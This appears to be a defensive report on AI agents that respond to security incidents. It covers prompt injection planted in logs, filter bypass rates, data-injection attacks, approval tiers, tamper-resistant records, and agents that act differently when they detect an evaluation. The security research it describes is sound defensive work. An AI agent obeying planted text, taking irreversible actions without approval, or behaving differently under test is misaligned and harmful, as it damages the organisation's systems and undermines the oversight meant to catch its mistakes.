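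If the agent wrongly reports no threat, it proposes no command and none of these checks runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. At the wholesale company, ordinary software could reopen any alert that the agent had dismissed as a backup if the backup server had no job at that time. Such a check would catch only the false explanations that someone had thought to check, so the company should also keep its conventional detection running and have analysts review a sample of closed alerts.

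### What the live test showed

Koutidis and colleagues tested their system on three simulated attacks against a connected computer. In one, the attacker used a reverse shell, a program that connects back to the attacker and accepts commands.

| Attack | Alerts | Actions the agent proposed | Were they right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 to block an address | Yes |
| Reverse shell | 14 | 1 to kill a process | Right action, wrong target |
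| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 to block an address | No, it should have disabled the account |

None of the 41 actions ran. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the system kept both kinds of error contained, but they had set it to require manual approval for every action. The test therefore shows that the approval gate held, but it is weaker evidence for the other checks.

According to the researchers, the manager would have rejected the order to kill a process, because the agent had taken the target from the wrong part of the alert and the value did not match the expected format. If that part had happened to contain a number, the order might have passed the format check and killed an unrelated process. The four orders to block the attacker's real address would probably have passed, but the stolen account would still have worked from another address.

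The test also included few attempts to deceive the agent. The paper mentions only one alert with an injection, which did not change the agent's response, so the results are better evidence of how the system handles ordinary mistakes than of how it would handle a determined attacker.

### How well a filter worked in front of the model

Koutidis and colleagues also put a filter around the model using NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for checking the inputs and outputs of language models. Before the main model reads a log, a separate model call classifies whether the log only describes an attack or contains instructions from an attacker. After the main model answers, a third call checks the answer for personal data and sensitive details such as internal addresses.

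They tested the filter on 200 logs with planted prompts and 1,000 harmless log lines, using a small open model called Phi-4.

| Setup | Attacks caught | False alarms | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no filter | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 seconds |
| Full filter | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 seconds |
| Pattern matching, then full filter | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 seconds |
| Smaller model first, full filter only for suspicious logs | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 seconds |

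The full filter is slow mainly because every log that passes needs three model calls in sequence, though it blocks an obvious attack in about half a second. The tests ran on one Apple computer, so faster hardware would help. At the measured speed, an investigation that read 50 logs one after another would take nearly 12 minutes for those calls alone. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable when people approve the actions, but not for immediate decisions such as whether to allow a login.

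In the faster setup, called a cascade, the smaller model wrongly cleared many attacks, so the full filter never checked them. Having the full filter check the cleared logs too brought the detection rate back to 95%. But this took an average of 3.64 model calls per log, more than using the full filter from the start.

The 94.5% figure probably doesn't apply to carefully disguised attacks. Three quarters of the planted prompts came unchanged from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, which test whether chatbots agree to harmful requests. The researchers placed these prompts in fields such as web request bodies. The other 50 also had disguises such as encoding, lookalike letters or a false system label. Pattern matching caught all 50, but the researchers had built it to reverse exactly those disguises.

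A request for something harmful stands out in a server log, but the repair advice in LogJack looks as if it belongs there, and commercial filters missed nearly all of it. Koutidis and colleagues did not test that kind of text. The false alarm rate may also be higher in practice, because the harmless lines they tested came from ordinary system logs, while an intrusion leaves scripts and commands that look more like attacks.

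An intruder could use the filter to hide by adding an obvious injection to the one log record that reveals the break-in. The filter would then block that record, and the main model would never see it. The company should therefore send blocked records to an analyst. The check on the model's answers could similarly block a report because it contains the compromised server's internal address.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of tools

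Developers can also build an agent so that planted text has little or no influence on which tools the agent uses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action after an agent has read it. Five of them could apply to the wholesale company's agent.

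| Design | How it would work | What planted text could still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns an analyst's request into a ready-made action and never sees the result | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it | The agent can't investigate |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any logs | Change the details passed to those calls | The agent can't follow an unexpected trail |
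| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each log and returns only a yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that log | The agent loses detail and may miss links between logs |
| Dual model | One model uses tools without seeing the logs, while another reads the logs without tools | Corrupt a value that the first model passes to a tool | The planner can't react freely to what the logs say |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and sends untrusted text to a model without tools | Corrupt a value inside the program | The program has to anticipate each branch |

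The sixth design removes the user's request from the context once the agent has acted on it. This mainly protects against malicious users, so it would do little against instructions planted in logs.

These designs are hard to apply to incident response because the evidence should influence what the agent does next. If the wholesale company's agent had to list its steps in advance, it would lose much of its advantage over a playbook. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

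As a middle course, the company could let the model that reads logs return only a yes or no, a time, or a machine name from the company's inventory. Planted text could still misdirect the investigation, but only into steps the designers had allowed. This is stricter than the structured output that Nakajima tested, where one model read the evidence, had access to the tools and formatted its final answer.

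CaMeL is the best-known system of this type. A planning model writes a Python program that decides which tools to call, and a second model without tools processes the untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's effect on normal performance as comparatively modest. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and defences based on prompts.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another separation defence, DRIFT, on several newer models. Attacks generally succeeded only a few per cent of the time, but agents completed between about a quarter and two thirds of ordinary tasks, depending on the model and defence. These were tasks for general-purpose assistants, and forensic agents would probably complete a smaller share of theirs because forensic work involves more unplanned steps.

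Separating instructions from data also fails to stop attacks that need no instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, planted false data that models mistook for trusted data. Like the closing brackets in Nakajima's attack, text in the body of an email can imitate the end of that email and the start of another from a trusted sender, and the imitation doesn't have to be exact.

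These attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time across six models when the data was in JSON format. Against agents with strong defences, conventional injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Choi and colleagues argue that agents also need to separate trusted from untrusted data. At the wholesale company, ordinary software could read the source computer directly from its field in the login record, so a username containing a fake second record could not change that value.

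### What can staff undo?

Before an agent makes a destructive change, software can save enough information to reverse it. *Parallax* (2026) requires this for every destructive action, an idea borrowed from databases, which log changes so they can recover from a failure. According to the paper, the method can't guarantee recovery from effects outside the system, such as an email that someone has already received.

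The command's effects may remain even after it is undone. Staff at the wholesale company could re-enable the backup account in seconds, but they could not create the backups missed while it was disabled. If they restored the file server at noon from a snapshot taken at 3 a.m., they would lose the morning's orders unless they saved those first. A disk snapshot also does not include the laptop's memory.

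Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five levels of reversibility. Their experiments with files, databases and browsers found that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand and what changed afterwards. For 118 of 481 tools, the tool's label implied a different level from the one they assigned. Their assigned levels are uncertain too, since a reviewer's ratings matched them in only 75 of 148 cases. A company should therefore rehearse recovery instead of relying on a tool's label.

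Many agents have no way to recover. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of effects outside the agent was even rarer. Where snapshots exist, the agent's credentials should not allow it to delete them, or it could cause a loss like the one at PocketOS.

### Logs that the agent can't change

Staff can reverse an agent's actions only if they know what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents should have no write access to logs, and that any request to delete logs should wait for human review. The software around the model, not the agent, should create the records.

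*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. If someone edits an old record, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next record. A person who controls the whole store could still rewrite the entire chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

The records also need to show where the agent's information came from. A list of commands would show that the agent disabled the backup account, but not which log entry led it to do so. In a test with 120 faulty runs, logs of tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults. Full records revealed 98.3%, with no false alarms in 120 normal runs. These records covered what entered the agent's context and memory, what its summaries left out and who had approved each action. The researchers created both the faults and the records meant to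 reveal them, so real results would probably be worse. The extra records added little overhead, averaging about half a kilobyte each and usually taking less than a tenth of a millisecond to create.

Delayed actions are harder to trace. If a fooled agent schedules a task to run an hour later, the operating system starts the program, and the agent may no longer be running. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording in the Linux kernel which model interaction led to each file. When another program later opens the file, the system connects that program to the same interaction.

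This slowed three test tasks by 4.5% to 8%. In two demonstrations, Bao and colleagues traced a delayed attack and a malicious instruction saved for a later session. They have not measured how often the system misses a connection or reports a false one. The system could run on the wholesale company's Linux file server, but not in its current form on the Windows laptop.

### When the agent itself may be compromised

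Staff should suspect the agent if it contacts an unfamiliar server, uses a credential it doesn't need, or gives a report that contradicts the logs. They then have to investigate the agent as well as the original intruder.

Guidance differs on what to do first. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containment. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives priority to stopping ongoing harm, with containment that staff can reverse. Revoking a credential destroys little evidence, so the wholesale company can do that immediately and make the copies before it resets anything:

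1. **Stop the agent.** Revoke its credentials at the services that accept them and disable its tools. An unsigned checklist from AI Investigations recommends doing this before touching the agent's process, then suspending the process instead of killing it. Suspending it preserves its memory, while revoking the credentials also stops an intruder who has copied them.
2. **Replace exposed credentials.** Change any other passwords the agent may have read, such as the backup account's.
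3. **Preserve the records.** Save the agent's instructions, context, raw outputs, tool calls and stored notes, along with the model's name and version. The Coalition for Secure AI stresses raw outputs because the same model may answer differently if staff repeat the request.
4. **Recheck its findings.** Find when the agent first read the planted text and review everything it concluded or changed after that, including alerts it closed. Search earlier cases for the same text too.
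5. **Restart from a clean state.** Remove any notes based on the planted text and begin a new session with read-only tools.

AI Investigations also advises investigators not to begin by asking the agent why it acted as it did, because its answer could contaminate the record and influence their memories. The planted text may still be in the agent's context, and a plausible explanation would not establish what caused the action.

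A second agent might be misled by the same text, so it should not be the only check on the findings. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI forensic tools can themselves become targets. For the records that matter most, analysts should compare the original logs with an independent source.

Deleting the planted text from the conversation may not be enough either. Some servers keep a cache of the model's intermediate calculations so that they don't have to process earlier text again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests on open-weight models in which calculations left over from deleted text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. A company that runs its own model should therefore clear the cache before restarting the agent.

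## Which actions should need human approval, and what evidence justifies fewer approvals?

An agent should need human approval for actions that are hard to undo or that affect many people. It can act alone when a mistake would do little harm but a delay could be serious, as with isolating one office laptop. A company can remove further approvals as evidence accumulates, but a few hundred tests without a failure can still miss rare errors.

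### Speed against irreversible harm

Many advocates of autonomy work for companies that sell it. An executive at Exaforce, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, argues in Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* that waiting for people leaves alerts uninvestigated while attackers use AI to move faster. Sophos told PCQuest that autonomous functions review and close more than 50% of the cases in its managed service. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that early detection achieves little if the response must still wait for manual approval.

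The main arguments for requiring human approval are accountability and the risk of irreversible harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance for defenders (2026) recommends human approval for high-impact or state-changing actions, and autonomy only for actions that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, a field technology chief at Splunk, which sells SOC software, argues that responsibility stays with named leaders because an AI system can't answer to a board or a regulator.

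The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Uninvestigated alerts are a good reason to let agents investigate, which few people oppose, but not to let them shut down servers. The Exaforce executive wants people to keep making the most consequential decisions, and Slankamenac would bar agents from some actions entirely. That leaves actions in between, such as disabling an account. Whether these should wait for approval depends largely on how much damage an intruder can do in the meantime.

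### How fast do intruders move?

The best recent measurements come from a UK AISI test, published on 1 December 2026, that two OpenAI models passed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had to gain administrative control of the research systems in a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in all 11 it completed. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

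A ten-minute wait for approval is about 1% of the 15.4-hour median, so these times do not show that companies need to remove approvals. Having nobody available to approve actions overnight is dangerous, though, because an attack that started at 6 p.m. would, at the median speed, finish before 9:30 the next morning.

Real intrusions could be slower. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let the models reach internal services from the start. The network had automated endpoint protection but no SOC. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable SOC.

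Attacks could also be faster, because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one. The times cover the whole attack, and an intruder can do serious damage well before the end. Ransomware could encrypt many of the wholesale company's invoices within minutes of starting. At $168 a run, an attacker could afford many attacks at once, and the on-call analyst might receive several urgent requests at the same time.

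In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used an AI coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, writes in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that people stepped in at only a handful of decision points, and that the agent moved between machines in a fraction of the days a skilled attacker would normally need.

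### A rule for acting without waiting

Suppose there is a probability *p* that an intruder controls a machine. The agent can contain the machine now or wait for a person to decide. Let *W* be the cost of acting against a healthy machine, and *D* the extra damage an intruder would do during the wait. The average costs are:

- acting now: (1 − *p*)*W*
- waiting: *pD*

Acting now is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pD*, which rearranges to:

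*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

The wholesale company might estimate the costs like this:

| Action | Cost of a wrong action (*W*) | Cost of delay (*D*) | Act without waiting if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | $500 | $20,000 | 2.4% |
| Stop the file server | $200,000 | $300,000 | 40% |

In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts, the agent acted on 99% of real attacks and 1% of harmless alerts, and a third of its isolations were correct. That is accurate enough to let the agent isolate laptops without human approval, but not the server. At the error rates that Begimher and colleagues measured, only 1.8% of the isolations would be correct, so the agent should need approval even for laptops.

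At exactly 2.4%, the rule lets the agent isolate 40 healthy laptops for each compromised one. Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept only one or two wrong actions in every hundred. A company that would not accept 40 wrong isolations for each correct one has probably set *W* too low, perhaps by leaving out analysts' time or the annoyance of employees who then try to avoid the security team.

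The rule also depends on several assumptions:

- The action works. If blocking an address would prevent only a tenth of the $20,000 damage, *D* is really $2,000 and the threshold rises to 20%.
- The reviewer decides correctly. If reviewers also make mistakes, waiting is worth less and the threshold should be lower.
- *D* includes only the damage done during the wait. Suppose $20,000 is the damage from a one-hour wait and the damage builds up evenly. An analyst who answers in three minutes reduces *D* to $1,000, and the threshold rises to 33%.
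- A correct action costs the same now or later. Stopping a compromised server also halts the order desk, but the company would pay for that after approval anyway, so the cost cancels out.
- Money captures the harm. It does not if a wrong action could injure someone or put the company out of business.

The third assumption points to an alternative to autonomy, which is paying someone to answer quickly at night. The company should first measure how long its staff actually take to respond, including at weekends, as the Exaforce executive recommends.

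The agent may also have a cheaper option than the two in the formula. Instead of stopping the file server, it could block one employee's account from using it. In the earlier case, where an intruder's job would delete every backup at six, the agent could pause the job. If a wrong pause costs $100 and losing the backups costs $300,000, the agent should pause the job whenever the probability that it is malicious is above about 0.03%.

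### When the intruder can change the estimate

The intruder writes some of the evidence the agent uses to estimate *p*. An intruder who wants to stay hidden will try to lower the estimate, but one who wants to disrupt the company can raise it. If the agent stops the file server whenever its estimate passes 40%, the intruder only has to plant enough false evidence to push the estimate past that threshold, and the shutdown will cost the company $200,000.

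If high-impact actions run automatically above a confidence threshold, an intruder can therefore try to push the score past it. Specialists from the SANS Institute and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud security tools, recommend sending these actions to a person regardless of confidence, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They would let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high.

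The model's own confidence is a poor estimate of *p*, as Mezzi and colleagues found. The company could instead start with the share of past alerts of the same kind that turned out to be real, then adjust it using only records that outsiders can't write, such as the backup server's schedule.

Even this is not fully safe, because an intruder can cause real suspicious events on healthy machines. Capping automatic actions, for example at five isolations an hour, would contain the damage. The intruder might use up the cap with false alarms before starting the real attack, so cases beyond the cap should go to an analyst at once.

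### Four tiers of action

Robert Saul manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents. In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026) recommends working out before an incident what the team can isolate without breaking production, and how much harm doing nothing would cause. These roughly correspond to *W* and *D*. Few companies can quantify them for every action, but they can sort actions by how easily staff could reverse them and how many people and systems they would affect.

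| Tier | What belongs in it | Examples at the wholesale company | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and record | Actions that change no system beyond ordinary traces | Searching stored logs, checking a downloaded intelligence feed | The agent |
| Act, then notify | Actions with narrow effects that staff can undo in minutes | Isolating an office laptop, ending one employee's sessions, pausing a job that deletes backups | The agent, up to an hourly limit |
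| Ask first | Actions that are hard to undo, affect many people or could alert the intruder | Stopping the file server, disabling a service account, restoring a machine, uploading a file to VirusTotal | An analyst or the system's owner |
| Never | Actions that remove safeguards or reach into other people's systems | Deleting logs or snapshots, changing its own permissions, logging in to the intruder's server | Nobody can approve these for the agent |

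Some actions belong in a higher tier than their reach suggests. Killing a process affects one program on one machine, but it destroys evidence, so the agent should ask first. Suspending the process could go in the second tier.

Closing an alert is also an action, even though it changes no system. If the agent wrongly closes the alert about the laptop, the intruder stays, and requiring approval for containment won't help. Analysts should review a sample of closed alerts. Aaron Bugal of Sophos considers these reviews especially important in the first 90 to 180 days.

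An agent could also bypass the tiers by dividing a large action into small ones. Isolating 50 laptops one at a time would shut down an office, even though each isolation belongs in the second tier. The software that enforces the tiers needs to count the total number of devices isolated.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leaves the choice of tier to designers and operators, not the agent. Slankamenac adds that a rule in the prompt is not enough. If disabling a privileged account needs approval, the agent should be unable to do it until someone approves.

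The joint guidance also suggests that several agents could approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person should also approve high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents is weak evidence when they have all read the same planted text.

The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. The joint guidance recommends that an uncertain agent stop and refer the problem to a person. This is sensible for most software, but ransomware keeps running while the agent waits. The company could approve a smaller action in advance. For example, if nobody responds within ten minutes to a request to stop the file server, the agent could block the employee's account from the server and call the next person on the list.

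### Approval fatigue and automation bias

A company that sends every action to an analyst for approval risks approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. It also risks automation bias, in which people trust a machine's advice over other evidence or overlook a problem because the machine did not mention it.

NIST warned about approval fatigue in a post of 27 August 2026. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that NIST compares it to the fatigue people develop from repeated login prompts on their phones. NIST says the post's topics came from public comments and discussions with industry, so the warning is informed but isn't based on a measurement of approval fatigue.

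Attackers have already exploited people's fatigue with repeated login requests. In 2022, an attacker with a stolen password sent an Uber contractor login requests until the contractor accepted one. An intruder could similarly wear down a reviewer by causing the agent to send dozens of harmless approval requests before the harmful one.

Evidence on automation bias is older and comes mostly from other fields. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event more often than those without it. Some also followed its wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it. SOC analysts are better trained than those students but have more alerts to handle in less time.

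A more accurate agent may make its reviewers worse at catching bad requests. Analysts soon learn to check an agent's requests if two thirds of them are wrong. But if only one in 200 is wrong, an analyst who handles 20 requests a day will see a bad one about every two weeks, after approving about 200 good ones.

The company can measure whether analysts read approval requests by occasionally adding one that it knows to be wrong and recording how often they refuse it. Ordinary software must block the action if an analyst approves the request. Without this test, a 99% approval rate could mean that the agent is excellent or that nobody is reading the requests.

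Careless approvals also undermine accountability. According to @IT, NIST is concerned that relying too heavily on approval makes it harder to establish who was responsible for an action. The record will show that an analyst approved the shutdown, even if they had ten seconds to decide and saw only one sentence.

One way to ask for approval less often is to use what NIST describes as a "flight plan", a range of actions that a person approves in advance. Controls stop the agent if it leaves that range. The wholesale company might let the agent read records on the laptop and the file server for four hours and isolate the laptop if necessary. An analyst would then make one careful decision instead of 40 quick ones. If the agent proposes the plan, it should do so before it reads anything the intruder could have written.

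### What the approver needs to see

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary mostly judges how well it is written. The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that an agent's account of itself is a claim, not evidence.

Take the earlier case in which planted text convinces the agent that attackers are using the backup account. Its summary might read: "The backup account is compromised and should be disabled immediately." An analyst with nothing else to go on would probably agree. A better request would also answer these questions:

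| Question | Answer on the approval screen |
|---|---|
| What exactly will run? | A command to disable the backup account on every machine |
| Which original records support it? | One failed login, with the claim in the username field |
| Who could have written them? | Anyone who can reach the login page |
| What evidence points the other way? | The account has had no unusual logins in 30 days |
| What is missing? | The backup server's own logs, which the agent could not read |
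| What depends on the target? | All nightly backups |
| Can staff undo it? | Yes, but they can't recreate the missed backups |
| What will happen during the wait? | No known damage, and the next backup starts in three hours |

With these answers, the analyst could refuse within a minute. Ordinary software should collect most of them directly from the original systems, because a fooled agent might select only the records that support its conclusion. The software also needs to show the reviewer any difference between what the model read and what a person would normally see, including hidden text.

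The analyst should be able to approve the action, refuse it, choose a smaller one, or ask for more evidence. An approval should cover only the exact command and target shown on the screen, and it should expire if the agent doesn't use it soon.

Investigations can last for hours, so a single review at the end may come too late to correct a mistake. The Splunk executive recommends showing interim findings and letting people interrupt or redirect the agent while it works.

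### Testing before removing an approval

Organizations usually start by letting the agent investigate and recommend while analysts make the decisions. According to the Exaforce executive, customers then gradually allow the agent to act on types of alert where it has a record of accurate conclusions. This approach produces good evidence about how the agent handles everyday alerts, but much less about how it handles deception, since in most weeks nobody is trying to deceive it.

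Vendors' success figures can also measure the wrong thing. One Exaforce customer, Invisible Technologies, cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved the work of more than six full-time employees. Those figures don't measure how many attacks the agent missed, and neither does the share of cases that Sophos closes autonomously.

Before letting the agent act alone, the wholesale company should replay its own past incidents. Testers give the agent the records available at the time and compare its decision with what staff later learned. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA recommend a similar test after an agent has misbehaved, to verify that the new controls would have caught the misbehavior. Replays are limited because the agent may ask for records that nobody saved, and a recorded intruder can't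 react to what the agent does.

The company also needs to plant test instructions in every field that an outsider can fill. These should include plausible false repairs as well as orders to ignore previous instructions, because the agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested resisted such orders but usually fell for the false repairs. The tests should also include false claims without any instruction, such as a scheduled task falsely labeled as a backup. As in Shah's tests, software should intercept dangerous commands before they run.

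Harmless controls are the same kinds of records without the planted text. They show whether the attack caused a bad action or the agent would have taken it anyway, as Claude Opus 4.6 may have done in some of Shah's trials. An agent that never acts would pass every attack test, so the controls should also include real intrusions where it should act.

All these tests need repeating whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. For example, OpenAI retests GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) found in earlier rounds. Changing the model can even reverse a result, since the written policy that Barbieri and colleagues tested helped one model and made the other worse.

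Old tests also become less informative as models learn to resist them. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, concluded from its own agent-hijacking experiments that evaluations must keep adapting to weaknesses not yet known. The joint guidance warns that agents may behave differently when they detect an evaluation, and that small changes in wording can change the results. Testers should therefore vary the wording and place some tests in the agent's everyday work, where it is less likely to detect them.

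### What zero failures can prove

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command in 160 trials in Shah's LogJack tests, but its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If trials are independent, an agent that fails on a share *q* of hostile inputs has a (1 − *q*)^*n* chance of completing *n* trials without a failure. With *q* at 2.3% and *n* at 160, that chance is about one in 40.

If an agent passes all 160 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate still extends to about 2.3% of hostile inputs. At that rate, an intruder who planted 30 independent texts would have about an even chance of at least one success.

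| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per 1,000 hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% | 71 |
| 160 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 3,700 | 0.1% | 1 |

Even 2.3% may be too low, because the 160 trials were not fully independent. Shah ran 32 different attacks five times each. If a model always responds to the same attack in the same way, the repeats add no information and the real sample is 32, which allows a failure rate of up to 10.9%. The right upper limit is probably between these two figures. A company with a limited budget will usually learn more from testing new attacks than from repeating old ones.

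The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The zero for Sonnet 4.6 counts only verbatim copies of the planted command and leaves out the other dangerous commands the model ran. The company should define failure before testing, because afterward it may be tempted to pick a definition that gives zero.

No number of trials can show how the agent will handle attacks unlike those in the test. The calculation treats hostile inputs as random draws from one collection, while a real intruder looks for an input that works. People who are free to invent new attacks should therefore test the agent too, and the technical limits should be designed on the assumption that one of these attacks will succeed.

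Harmless alerts are much easier to collect. In the earlier SOC example, nine out of ten isolations would be correct only if the agent acted on no more than one in 1,800 harmless alerts. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 6,600 harmless alerts without a mistake. A SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a month could collect that many within a month by recording what the agent would have done. Analysts would still need to confirm that the alerts were harmless.

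The company can then remove one approval at a time, starting with the action that is easiest to reverse. It should also decide beforehand when it would reinstate the approval, such as after two wrong isolations in a week.

### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 much of the official work that would bear on agents was still a plan. In August of that year, NIST proposed a set of control overlays, which are lists of security controls adapted to particular uses of AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced that they would cover both single agents and groups of agents. By late October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only a discussion outline for predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use for AI.)

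In 2025, CISA and its partners issued related guidance on AI in the systems that run industrial machinery, and the NSA and its partners issued guidance on AI data security, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026). NIST's incident response guide, also from 2025, already allowed automated containment.

The joint guidance on agents from six agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is much more specific. Under it, agents may not take high-impact actions without prior approval, and operators should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that would exclude the wholesale company's agent, which has administrator rights on two machines.

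The Australian Signals Directorate, one of those agencies, later published advice that allows responder agents to do more. Its 27 May guidance for defenders describes AI running several response playbooks at once, with people overseeing high-impact decisions. It requires human approval for destructive or irreversible recovery steps, such as restoring a system. In July the agency advised starting with lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The most sensible reading of the three documents together is that a company should begin with read-only investigation but need not limit agents to low-risk work permanently.

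NIST's later work focuses on agents' identity and permissions. On 27 October it published ten principles for agent identity, including temporary and revocable access, records the agent can't alter, and more human involvement as the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In a March report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, NIST (2026) had noted repeated calls for more guidance.

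The joint guidance recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's autonomy. But it gives no acceptable error rate or minimum number of trials, so each company has to choose its own.

The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October also have an important gap for responder agents. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and they count text planted by an attacker as an instruction. If planted text made the wholesale company's agent stop the file server, that would not be a control incident, though it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A company that uses this definition to count its agent's failures should also record successful prompt injections.
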